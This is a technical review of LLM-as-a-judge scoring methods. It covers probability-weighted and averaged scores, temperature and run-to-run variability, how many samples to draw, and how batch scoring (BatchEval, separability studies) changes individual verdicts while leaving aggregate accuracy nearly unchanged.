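Liu and colleagues used both methods in G-EVAL. GPT-3.5 provided probabilities, but GPT-4 didn't at the time, so they estimated GPT-4's from 20 scores sampled at a temperature of 1. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses the same kind of estimate for Gemini and Claude models, which also didn't provide probabilities.

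Averaging 20 scores is precise enough to separate summaries A and B, whose weighted scores are 0.8 apart. The standard deviation for A is 0.49 for a single score and 0.11 for an average of 20. If the weighted scores were 0.1 apart, averages of 20 would put the summaries in the right order only about three quarters of the time.

Reading the probabilities takes one call, but the model may give some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as "The". If 3 and 4 each have a probability of 0.45 and "The" has 0.10, the formula gives 3.15, although 3 and 4 are equally likely. Dividing by the total probability of the scores corrects this to 3.5.

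*Auditing the Judge* (2026) does the same for yes-or-no verdicts, after adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. It also mentions a commercial API that returns only the 20 most probable tokens. Twenty tokens are usually enough for a scale from 1 to 5, but they leave out most of the scores on a scale from 1 to 100.

Several studies found that the probabilities add useful information. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scores companies' climate disclosures, weighting scores by their probabilities separated "A-List" companies from the rest more clearly. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining evaluators' outputs, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.263 when it used only the scores the models wrote, 0.310 with only the probability-based scores and 0.367 with both.

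### Why weighting lowered G-EVAL's Kendall correlation

Weighting raised G-EVAL's average Spearman correlation on SummEval but lowered its Kendall correlation with GPT-4. The results for each criterion help to explain why:

| Model and criterion | Spearman, unweighted | Spearman, weighted | Kendall, unweighted | Kendall, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: coherence | 0.359 | 0.440 | 0.313 | 0.335 |
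| GPT-3.5: consistency | 0.361 | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.318 |
| GPT-3.5: fluency | 0.339 | 0.424 | 0.323 | 0.347 |
| GPT-3.5: relevance | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.288 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4: coherence | 0.560 | 0.582 | 0.472 | 0.457 |
| GPT-4: consistency | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.459 | 0.425 |
| GPT-4: fluency | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.473 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4: relevance | 0.511 | 0.547 | 0.444 | 0.433 |

Weighting puts some tied pairs in the right order, but when the probabilities are almost identical, the order it gives them is close to random.

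With the usual correction for ties, breaking ties almost at random lowers Kendall's τ. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator of τ but makes the denominator smaller, so an evaluator loses little by tying difficult pairs. Suppose τ is 0.45, the evaluator ties a fifth of the pairs, and people tie none. Breaking the ties then raises τ only if the evaluator gets more than about 62% of them right. If it gets 58% right, its scores contain more information about quality than before, but τ falls.

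Ties in the human ratings have a similar effect. When people give both summaries a 5, neither order is correct, so breaking the evaluator's tie only makes the denominator larger. Such ties are common for consistency, the criterion on which GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell most and the only one on which GPT-3.5's fell.

The lower Kendall correlation is therefore weak evidence against weighting. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation in all eight rows, though the gains for consistency and fluency with GPT-4 were tiny.

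### What averaging can remove

Averaging helps for a simple mathematical reason. Let s₁ to s_N be the sampled scores for one item, m their mean and y the human rating. Each score's error splits into two parts:

sᵢ − y = (sᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the scores gives

average of (sᵢ − y)² = average of (sᵢ − m)² + (m − y)²

The cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. The first term on the right is the variance of the scores, so

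squared error of the mean = average squared error of the single scores − variance

For example, if the sampled scores are 3, 4, 4 and 5 and the human rating is 4.5, the mean score is 4 and its squared error is 0.25. The squared errors of the single scores are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.75. The variance of the scores is 0.50, and 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, which matches the squared error of the mean, so the identity holds.

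Now suppose the model is one point stricter and gives 2, 3, 3 and 4. The variance is still 0.50, but the average squared error of the single scores is 2.75, so the mean has a squared error of 2.25. Averaging removes the same amount as before and leaves the strictness untouched. If every score has the same bias b plus independent random error with variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean is

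b² + σ²/N

Drawing more scores shrinks only the second term.

Yuan and colleagues use the identity to argue for changing the other items in the prompt between rounds so that the scores vary more. Extra variance makes the mean more accurate only if the average squared error of the single scores rises by less than the variance does. The scores 2, 4, 5 and 5 also have a mean of 4. Their variance is 1.50 instead of 0.50, but their average squared error is 1.75 instead of 0.75, so the mean is no more accurate.

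Averaging repeated scores often leaves most of the error in place. *LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each. Averaging any number of scores from the same model would remove only the differences between those scores, which accounted for 7.8% of the variance. Differences in the models' overall strictness accounted for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays for another 14.3%.

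Using human-scored essays corrected for the models' strictness better than repeated scoring could. Subtracting each model's average offset from the human scores, measured on 100 essays, reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000. Measuring the offset on only ten essays reduced the error to 167.

The correction still left many errors in individual decisions. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the correction it wrongly failed 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

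### The mean against the most likely score

The most thorough comparison of the mean score with the most likely score is in Wang, Zhang and Choi's *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench. The models scored each response from 1 to 9 in its own prompt, scored both in one prompt, or said which was better. Each model did this with and without first writing a brief explanation. An evaluator got one point for picking the right response and half a point for a tie.

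The mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench for scoring responses one at a time and for picking the better response.

| Task and model | Explanation first, most likely | Explanation first, mean | No explanation, most likely | No explanation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Scoring: Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
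| Scoring: Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Scoring: Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |
| Picking: GPT-4o | 88.4 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Picking: Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 | 74.2 | 58.9 | 68.6 |
| Picking: Mistral 7B | 56.3 | 63.9 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Picking: Prometheus 2 7B | 59.6 | 69.7 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

When the models scored responses one at a time, ties explain most of the accuracy gap between the mean and the most likely score. Without an explanation, both responses had the same most likely score in 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. In those tied pairs, the mean picked the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. The two methods were about equally accurate on the remaining pairs.

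On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (20%) than on a shorter scale, but ties between means rounded to whole numbers fell from 16% to 3%. A designer who needs whole numbers can therefore round the mean on a long scale. Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that the mean of five sampled scores beats a majority vote is consistent with these results.

When the models picked the better of two responses, most of the gain came from how the two methods combined results. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a model gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when B comes first. Combining the two verdicts gives a tie, because the model picked A once and B once. Adding the probabilities before choosing a winner gives A 1.3 and B 0.7, so A wins.

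In a test that allowed ties, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when the evaluator combined the probabilities first. Choosing between the mean and the most likely verdict then made little difference.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a risk-averse mean, which lowers a score when the model assigns probability to much lower ones. It subtracts the lower semi-deviation, a version of the standard deviation that counts only scores below the mean. If all the probability is on 3, the score stays at 3, but if it is split evenly between 2 and 4, the score drops from 3 to 2.29. Compared with the ordinary mean, this raised accuracy on RewardBench only from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama, so the ordinary mean provides nearly all of the benefit.

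### How an explanation narrows the distribution

The same experiment helps explain why asking for an explanation first sometimes lowers accuracy. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its score distribution was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 1 to 9, that is a drop from about 0.8 points to 0.3. With such a narrow spread, the mean provides little information beyond the most likely score.

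On RewardBench, removing the explanation raised the four models' average accuracy by 6.5 points when the evaluator used the mean score, but by only 1.4 points when it used the most likely score. With the mean, leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of the 40 cases where the models scored responses, either singly or in pairs.

The small models did need an explanation to pick the better of two responses. Without one, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance. It reached 81.6% when it scored each response separately without an explanation, so a small model may not need to compare pairs.

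The narrower distribution doesn't prove that the model is more certain. One analysis might point out that a summary repeats itself, after which the model is almost sure of a 3. Another might praise the order of the sentences and lead to a 4. The full variance has two parts:

variance of the score = average variance after a given analysis + variance between analyses

Probabilities read after a single analysis reflect only how much the score varies given that analysis. To capture how much it varies between analyses, the designer has to sample several analyses and average their scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't test that, and they used only one prompt for analyses in each setting. Their results are therefore evidence against reading probabilities after one analysis, but not against Chiang and Lee's method of averaging 20 scores, each with its own analysis.

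### Scores that contradict comparisons

A false tie can also make a model's scores conflict with its own comparisons. The model may give two responses a 4 but prefer one of them in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a conflict, along with cases where the lower-scored response wins or ties the comparison.

The method asks for a score from 1 to 100, weights the scores by probability and converts the result to the original five-point scale. With Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Most of the improvement came from weighting, since a G-EVAL-style weighted score already reduced conflicts to 15.77%.

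Some of this reduction comes from how conflicts are counted. When the scores tie but the comparison has a winner, even breaking the tie at random would remove half of the conflicts. TrustJudge did less well on a separate accuracy test, which counted how often each method's score was closer to the reference score. On the five-point scale, its score was closer than the ordinary score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the model, where 50% would mean no difference.

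Comparisons can also contradict one another. A model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or it may judge A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. The baseline recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts. With Llama 3.1 70B, this left contradictions in 15.22% of groups of five responses, and most of them involved ties. Adding up the probabilities from both orders instead reduced the figure to 4.40%, but the share of comparisons that matched the reference rose only from 80.42% to 81.61%.

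Anyone who implements TrustJudge should check how the code normalises the probabilities. The printed formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves. If a model were certain of a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, this formula would produce a score of about 3.5. The paper's text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which avoids this problem.

### Temperature

At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For summary A, a temperature of 0.3 changes the probabilities of 3 and 4 from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.79 and 0.21. The average of many samples falls from about 3.4 to about 3.2, and at temperature 0 it is 3. Lowering the temperature thus brings the average closer to the most likely score, which may be why Chiang and Lee's correlations fell when they sampled at 0.3 instead of 1.

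Other studies found that temperature greatly affects individual scores but has little effect on the overall results. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an evaluator scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The Spearman correlation between the mean scores and the known order of the responses stayed at about 0.88.

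Li and colleagues' study of grading scales also found that agreement with people hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0 for the two models tested, and that the choice of scale mattered more. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2's average error in marking physics answers was about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. A temperature near 1 is therefore a reasonable choice when averaging several scores, while a low temperature is safer if the evaluator draws only one.

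### Differences between identical runs

At a temperature of 0, a model should give the same score every time, but scores from models that run on a provider's servers often vary. According to the physics study, this happens because the provider processes many requests together and because some models use different parts of their neural network for the same request on different runs.

How much repeated scores vary depends on the model. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each scored the same 15 exam answers three times at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs for 94% of items.

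Consistency can be much worse when sampling is on. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on each of several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, alpha between runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.563 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of items.

They also measured how well the models detect factual errors in summaries. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct and on faulty summaries:

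| Model | Single run, sampling on | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning sampling off made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than those from a single sampled run. A majority vote over three runs was more accurate than either for every model.

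Averages over a whole benchmark can hide much of this variation. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. Three runs with the same setup gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the outcomes changed between two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out.

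Written reasoning made the outcomes less repeatable, presumably because a small difference early in the reasoning can change everything that follows. In the setups where GPT-4.1 reasoned first, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave only a verdict. The greater stability of the verdict-only version of the default setup is not evidence of better judgement, because that version also called far more ties (43.5% instead of 18.5%) and its instructions differed in other ways.

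Unstable scores matter more when someone uses them to pick the best output. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), an evaluator scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the versions, but the same version or versions had or tied for the top score in all three rounds for only 41.0% of the tables.

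### How many scores to draw

The number of scores needed depends on how much they vary and what they are for. For *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 plans for a space mission five times each. The reliability of one score was 0.748, where 1 means that repeated scores are identical, and the reliability of the average of five was 0.937. These figures fit the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory:

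reliability of the average of k scores = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of one score. With r = 0.748, the formula gives:

| Scores averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A designer can therefore score a few dozen items twice, calculate r and decide how many scores are worth sampling. The first few extra scores bring most of the gain. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which scores AI models on safety scenarios, also found that stability improved most between one and five runs. With ten runs, the scores were stable to within about one point out of 100.

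When repeated scores agree closely, five are more than needed. At a temperature of 0.7 in *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of the 12 models needed only one score per essay to reach a reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed two.

Close comparisons need more runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good responses 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the majority verdict of all 50 with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable pairs. Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses in each run, so some of these differences reflect a preference for the first position rather than random variation. Judging every pair equally often in both orders would cancel out some of that preference.

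Scoring each item once or twice may be enough to rank whole systems, because the random errors also average out across items. However, these errors can still affect the order of systems with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The remaining uncertainty was small compared with the gap between good and bad models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

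If individual decisions matter, extra scores should go to difficult items. In Yorke's experiment, a rerun changed 43.4% of exact ties but only about 5% of outcomes with a clear winner. A designer could score every item twice and draw more scores only when the two disagree or fall close to the pass mark.

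## Scoring several items in one prompt

Drawing more scores costs more, partly because every call repeats the same instructions. In batch scoring, several items share them.

Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, proposed batching to save money, with costs that fall almost in inverse proportion to the number of items per prompt. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each item takes 100, an item needs 1,100 input tokens when scored alone but only 140 in a batch of 25, its own 100 plus a 40-token share of the instructions. Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024), in *BatchPrompt*, point out that scoring items separately wastes the most tokens when a short item follows long instructions and several examples.

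The other reason to batch is that a model may be better able to tell a good summary from a mediocre one when it can compare ten of them. Comparison helps only if the other items affect each score, which is a problem for someone who batches to save money and wants each item scored as if it were alone.

### BatchEval

Yuan and colleagues designed BatchEval for comparison. They reasoned that people judge a text partly by the other texts they have read, while a model that scores items singly has only the criterion to go by. The method works as follows:

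1. A program divides the items at random into batches of ten.
2. For each batch, the model gets the criterion and all ten items, with an instruction to compare them. It analyses every item briefly without scoring any.
3. The model then gives all ten scores, as decimals.
4. The program sorts the items by their new scores, cuts the sorted list into ten equal groups and builds each new batch from one item of every group. With 100 items, one batch would contain the items ranked 1st, 11th, 21st and so on up to 91st.
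5. After five rounds, the program averages each item's five scores.

Decimal scores are more useful when a model scores several items together than when it scores one alone. If people would rate two replies 2.2 and 1.8, a model that reads each reply separately may give both a 2. A model that reads them together can tell that one is better, and it needs decimals to express the difference.

Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts matter, using GPT-4 to score the dialogue replies in Topical-Chat. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human ratings.

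| Version of BatchEval | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.752 |
| Whole-number scores | 0.739 |
| Analyse all items, rank them, then score | 0.734 |
| New random batches in each round | 0.731 |
| Analyse and score one item after another | 0.728 |
| Batches of items with similar scores | 0.671 |

When the model scores each item straight after analysing it, it scores the early items without having analysed the later ones, which may be why this version did worse. The ranking result is more surprising, because people often find it easier to rank texts before scoring them. When the researchers deleted the rankings from GPT-4's output and had it score the items again from the analyses, the correlation rose to 0.751. GPT-4 had apparently relied too much on its ranking and too little on the analyses.

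On four benchmarks, BatchEval agreed with people more closely than the best rival did. That rival is Chiang and Lee's method, with the analysis placed before the score, except on QAGS, where it is G-EVAL. The last column compares BatchEval's cost per item with that of Chiang and Lee's method.

| Benchmark | Items | Best rival | BatchEval | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | dialogue replies | 0.682 | 0.752 | 77% |
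| FED | whole dialogues | 0.703 | 0.750 | 40% |
| HANNA | short stories | 0.529 | 0.589 | 64% |
| QAGS | factual accuracy of summaries | 0.599 | 0.682 | 75% |

The average gain is 0.065, or 10.5%, at 64% of the cost. (The printed QAGS figure for BatchEval seems too low, since the correlations for its two halves, 0.785 and 0.618, average 0.702.)

BatchEval costs less mainly because it draws five scores per item, while the competing methods draw 20. However, those methods draw all 20 outputs from the same prompt, so the prompt is charged for only once, while BatchEval needs a new prompt in every round. The competing methods would also cost less with five scores, although Yuan and colleagues report that they keep improving up to about 20.

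The gain in agreement also depends on the model and the task. On FED, batching raised the correlation by 0.033 for Llama 2 70B but by only 0.010 for GPT-3.5. On Topical-Chat, adding scored examples to Chiang and Lee's method closed part of the gap. BatchEval did poorly on the research questions that Fujisaki and colleagues collected.

BatchEval was also much less sensitive to damaged text. When the researchers replaced 5% of the words in the dialogues with synonyms and deleted another 5%, the correlation fell from 0.703 to 0.594 for Chiang and Lee's method but only from 0.750 to 0.747 for BatchEval. Every item in a batch had similar damage, so comparisons between them probably changed little. This insensitivity helps if the damage is irrelevant to the criterion, but an evaluator of fluency should react to missing words.

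### Mixed batches and batch size

Batches of similar items did worse than scoring items singly with Chiang and Lee's method (0.671 against 0.682). Yuan and colleagues explain this with a measure they call batch bias:

batch bias = |sum of the scores in this batch − sum of the same items' average scores over all rounds| / number of items

Suppose ten good replies average 2.7 over all rounds, on a scale from 1 to 3. If the model scores them together and spreads its scores out to tell them apart, they might average only 2.2 in that round. The batch bias is then 0.5, and most of the replies have scores that are too low. A mixed batch of good and bad replies gives the model examples of both ends of the scale. Across the three ways of forming batches, the model's scores agreed more closely with people's when batch bias was lower.

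In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in search. A search engine had ranked 100 passages, and a model graded them in five prompts of 20. When each prompt held 20 consecutive passages from the ranking, the same grade meant different things in different prompts. Assigning the passages to the five prompts in rotation raised the quality of the final ranking from 0.370 to 0.422 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant passages near the top.

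Larger batches helped BatchEval only up to a point. On FED, Yuan and colleagues tried batches of one, two, five and ten, and the correlation generally rose at first and then fell. A larger batch offers more comparisons, and its make-up varies more between rounds, so the scores vary more and averaging removes more of their error. But the model also has to keep track of more texts, which makes each score less accurate, and eventually this loss outweighs the gain. The turning point came slightly later for the average of five rounds than for a single round. It also depended on the model, as Llama 2 13B benefited only from batches of two or three, while ten worked well across tasks for the stronger models.

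Comparison helps with only some tasks. A model that Frohmann and colleagues trained on batches was better at finding the passages needed to answer a question when it saw candidate passages together (by 0.043 on nDCG@10), perhaps because the needed passages complement one another. Seeing the other passages made no measurable difference when the task was to judge whether a passage was relevant to a search.

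### When a verdict depends on the other items

Most people who batch to save money assume that the other items don't matter. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call this assumption separability. An evaluator is separable if the verdict on an item stays the same whatever other items are in the prompt and wherever the item stands among them. In symbols, let Y_i(c) be the verdict on item i in context c, where the context consists of the item's position, the set of other items and their order. Separability means that

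Y_i(c) = Y_i(c′) for every item i and all contexts c and c′

An ordinary language model isn't guaranteed to score each item in a batch independently. When it writes the twelfth verdict in a batch of 25, it has already read the other 24 texts and written 11 verdicts, all of which can influence the twelfth.

Xie and Alanwar measured the effect on three tasks, with 2,000 items each: rating how harmful a social-media comment is, grading a student's short answer to a science question, and predicting the star rating that goes with a review. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. The researchers used a cut-off to turn each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to flag a comment.

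In one case, a student had correctly written that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone, partially correct in two of the batches, and correct in the third. It gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.85 every time.

As a baseline, the researchers kept the batches the same and only renamed the items' labels, reworded the instruction or ran the prompts one at a time. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed when they put the items into new batches, then the largest percentage for any of these trivial changes.

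| Model | Harm | Answer grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 / 4.6 | 12.9 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 / 6.2 | 11.7 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0 / 4.4 | 10.7 / 4.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7 / 5.9 | 21.7 / 8.4 | 3.5 / 2.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2 / 6.5 | 15.6 / 8.0 | 2.9 / 1.3 |

On harm and answer grading, regrouping the items into different batches changed 11–22% of decisions, at least 6.5 percentage points more than any trivial change did. This happened even though the grading prompt told the models to grade each answer on its own.

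An ordinary accuracy check would hardly have revealed the problem, because batching changed agreement with human labels by between −0.033 and +0.010 AUROC compared with judging items alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item (such as a harmful comment) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect evaluator.

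Star ratings were much more stable because the task was easy. The models' AUROC was 0.96, so few reviews were close to the cut-off. Re-dealing the batches still changed the written rating of 16–21% of reviews, but mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off, such as four and five stars.

Larger models were less affected on average. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, re-dealing changed 6–15% of decisions on harm and answer grading, 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than any trivial change did. Gemma 4 31B was the most stable, while Qwen3-32B changed 14.6% of its decisions on harm. On that task, the larger models' AUROC rose by 0.011 to 0.057 in batches, because they had given many comments the same rating when judging them one at a time. Judged by AUROC alone, batching would therefore have looked like an improvement.

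Batching can change a model's decisions even when the batch is small or the model was sure about the item alone. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of the smaller models' decisions differed from their decisions on the same items alone, compared with 12–23% with fifty. Regrouping the items into different batches also changed 6–21% of the decisions that a model had been sure about when it saw the item alone.

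### Order, position and membership

A re-dealt item has different neighbours, a different position and a different order of items around it. Xie and Alanwar separated these factors by changing only some of them at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on harm:

| What changes for an item | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the other items | 9.3% |
| Order and the item's own position | 12.8% |
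| Order and the set of other items | 13.0% |
| All of these | 14.9% |

Shuffling the same 25 comments changes 12.8% of decisions, and regrouping comments into new batches changes 14.9%. The 2.1-point difference is due to which other items are in the prompt. Subtracting 13.0 from 14.9 in the same way attributes 1.9 points to position. Most of the rest comes from order. The figure for order alone is probably slightly low because it comes from only five positions in the batch, including the unusually stable first one.

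To compare tasks, the researchers also estimated each factor's share on a finer scale, assuming that each decision depends on whether an underlying score is above or below a cut-off. Order accounted for 42–69% of the difference between two random divisions, and position for 9–32%. In a later experiment with more reorderings, the estimated share for membership was 11–22%.

When a model scores several items in one prompt, both the other texts and its own earlier verdicts affect its decisions. The researchers stopped the model just before it judged an item, edited what came before and recorded the new decision. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions on harm and answer grading, and replacing only the other texts changed 9–26%. When they shuffled the other items, the verdict in the first position, which has no earlier verdicts to influence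 it, was much more stable than the rest. A batch can therefore cause the same kind of anchoring as a prior score in the prompt.

### Why small shifts flip many decisions

It may seem odd that batching can change one decision in seven and barely affect AUROC. The explanation is that a decision flips whenever a score crosses the cut-off, however small the shift. Let D be the share of the variance in the underlying scores that comes from the context. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is at the median, then

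flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

When the context contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip, rising to 14.4% when it contributes 10%. The flip rate grows with the square root of D because the number of items close enough to the cut-off to flip is proportional to the size of a typical shift, while D is proportional to the square of that size.

The loss in AUROC, by contrast, is roughly proportional to D itself. Suppose an evaluator has an AUROC of 0.80, half the items are positive and the cut-off lies midway between the positive and negative groups. If the context then adds noise that makes up a tenth of the variance within each group, AUROC falls by only about 0.012, but about 12% of decisions differ between two random contexts.

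### Voting over reorderings

In *BatchPrompt*, Lin and colleagues had already found that an item's position in a batch can change its answer and that quality can fall as batches grow. Their remedy is to run the same batch in several orders and take a majority vote. Xie and Alanwar tested how much this helps when the items are divided into batches differently. On harm and answer grading, voting over three orders left 71–76% of the answer flips between two random divisions of the items into batches. Five orders left 60–69%, and nine left 52–60% but required nine runs per batch instead of one.

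Voting over reorderings can't remove the effect of which items share a batch, because the items stay the same. Even without that effect, the researchers' model predicts that nine votes would leave 42–45% of the flips. The flip rate again scales roughly with the square root of the variance from the context, so averaging nine scores cuts that variance to a ninth but the flip rate only to about a third. A majority vote removes slightly fewer flips than an average, as it does with repeated scores for one item.

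Shuffling the items into new batches before each vote also addresses the effect of which items share a batch, but it doesn't recover the verdicts the items would get alone. On harm and answer grading, a single random batch disagreed with single-item judging on 11–20% of decisions, and the majority vote of fifteen random batches still disagreed on 8–18%. Part of the effect of batching is therefore systematic. BatchEval's average over five re-formed batches probably has the same limit, though this isn't a problem if the designer wants comparative scores.

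However, single-item verdicts aren't necessarily correct. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the single-item verdict differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more often.

Training can make a model's scores less sensitive to item order without extra calls. Frohmann and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on batches in two different orders, with a penalty for any difference between an item's two scores. They then shuffled sets of search results and compared which passages scored above a cut-off each time. The passages above the cut-off had an average overlap of 0.84 (1 means identical), compared with 0.66 after ordinary training and 0.71 for GPT-5.4, which did not have this training. The five training methods in the study differed by no more than 0.010 in ranking quality, so comparing ranking quality alone would not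 have revealed the difference in stability.

### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. In the study, eight commercial models classified 3,962 tweets by relevance to content moderation, framing, stance and topic. For six of the models, accuracy with batches of 100 tweets was within 2 percentage points of single-item accuracy, while token costs fell by over 80%. Several models classified topic more accurately in larger batches, possibly because the other tweets clarified the boundaries between categories.

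With 250 or more tweets in a prompt, two small OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points and often returned output that the program couldn't read. Google's and Alibaba's models lost 3 to 4 points at 1,000 tweets, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points.

Pipal and colleagues also put several coding questions in the same prompt. With up to ten questions, performance fell by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), however, reports that combining criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two evaluators more lenient.

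The tweet study used one fixed shuffle and ran each condition once, so it couldn't show whether a tweet's label would change in another batch. Accuracy alone leaves that open. For yes-or-no decisions, let e_A and e_B be the shares of items that two runs get wrong, and e_AB the share that both get wrong. The runs disagree on exactly those items that one gets wrong and the other gets right, so

flip rate = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

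For example, two runs might each misjudge 250 of 1,000 comments, with 180 errors in common. Both runs are 75% accurate, but they disagree on 140 comments, a flip rate of 14%. At this accuracy, the flip rate could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how many errors the runs share.

Two runs that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of yes-or-no decisions, and higher accuracy lowers that limit. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) recommends the largest batch that keeps accuracy at 95% or more, provided the errors don't cluster towards the end of the batch. Meeting that standard limits instability, but models often can't reach it on ambiguous tasks.

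Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, show that batching can improve average performance while making most of the decisions it changes worse. They had two models read titles and abstracts, one at a time and in batches of 20, to decide which studies to include in five literature reviews. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. They measured performance by F2, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a missed study more than a wrongly included one. Llama's F2 rose by as much as 0.096 in one review and fell by as much as 0.101 in another.

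In the review with the largest improvement, where only 71 of 2,048 studies were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 from 0.37 to 0.46. It moved 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", but only 29 of them were relevant. Overall, 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. F2 still rose because it gives so much weight to finding relevant studies. This might suit a team that will read every included study in full, but it would not suit one that relies on the individual decisions.

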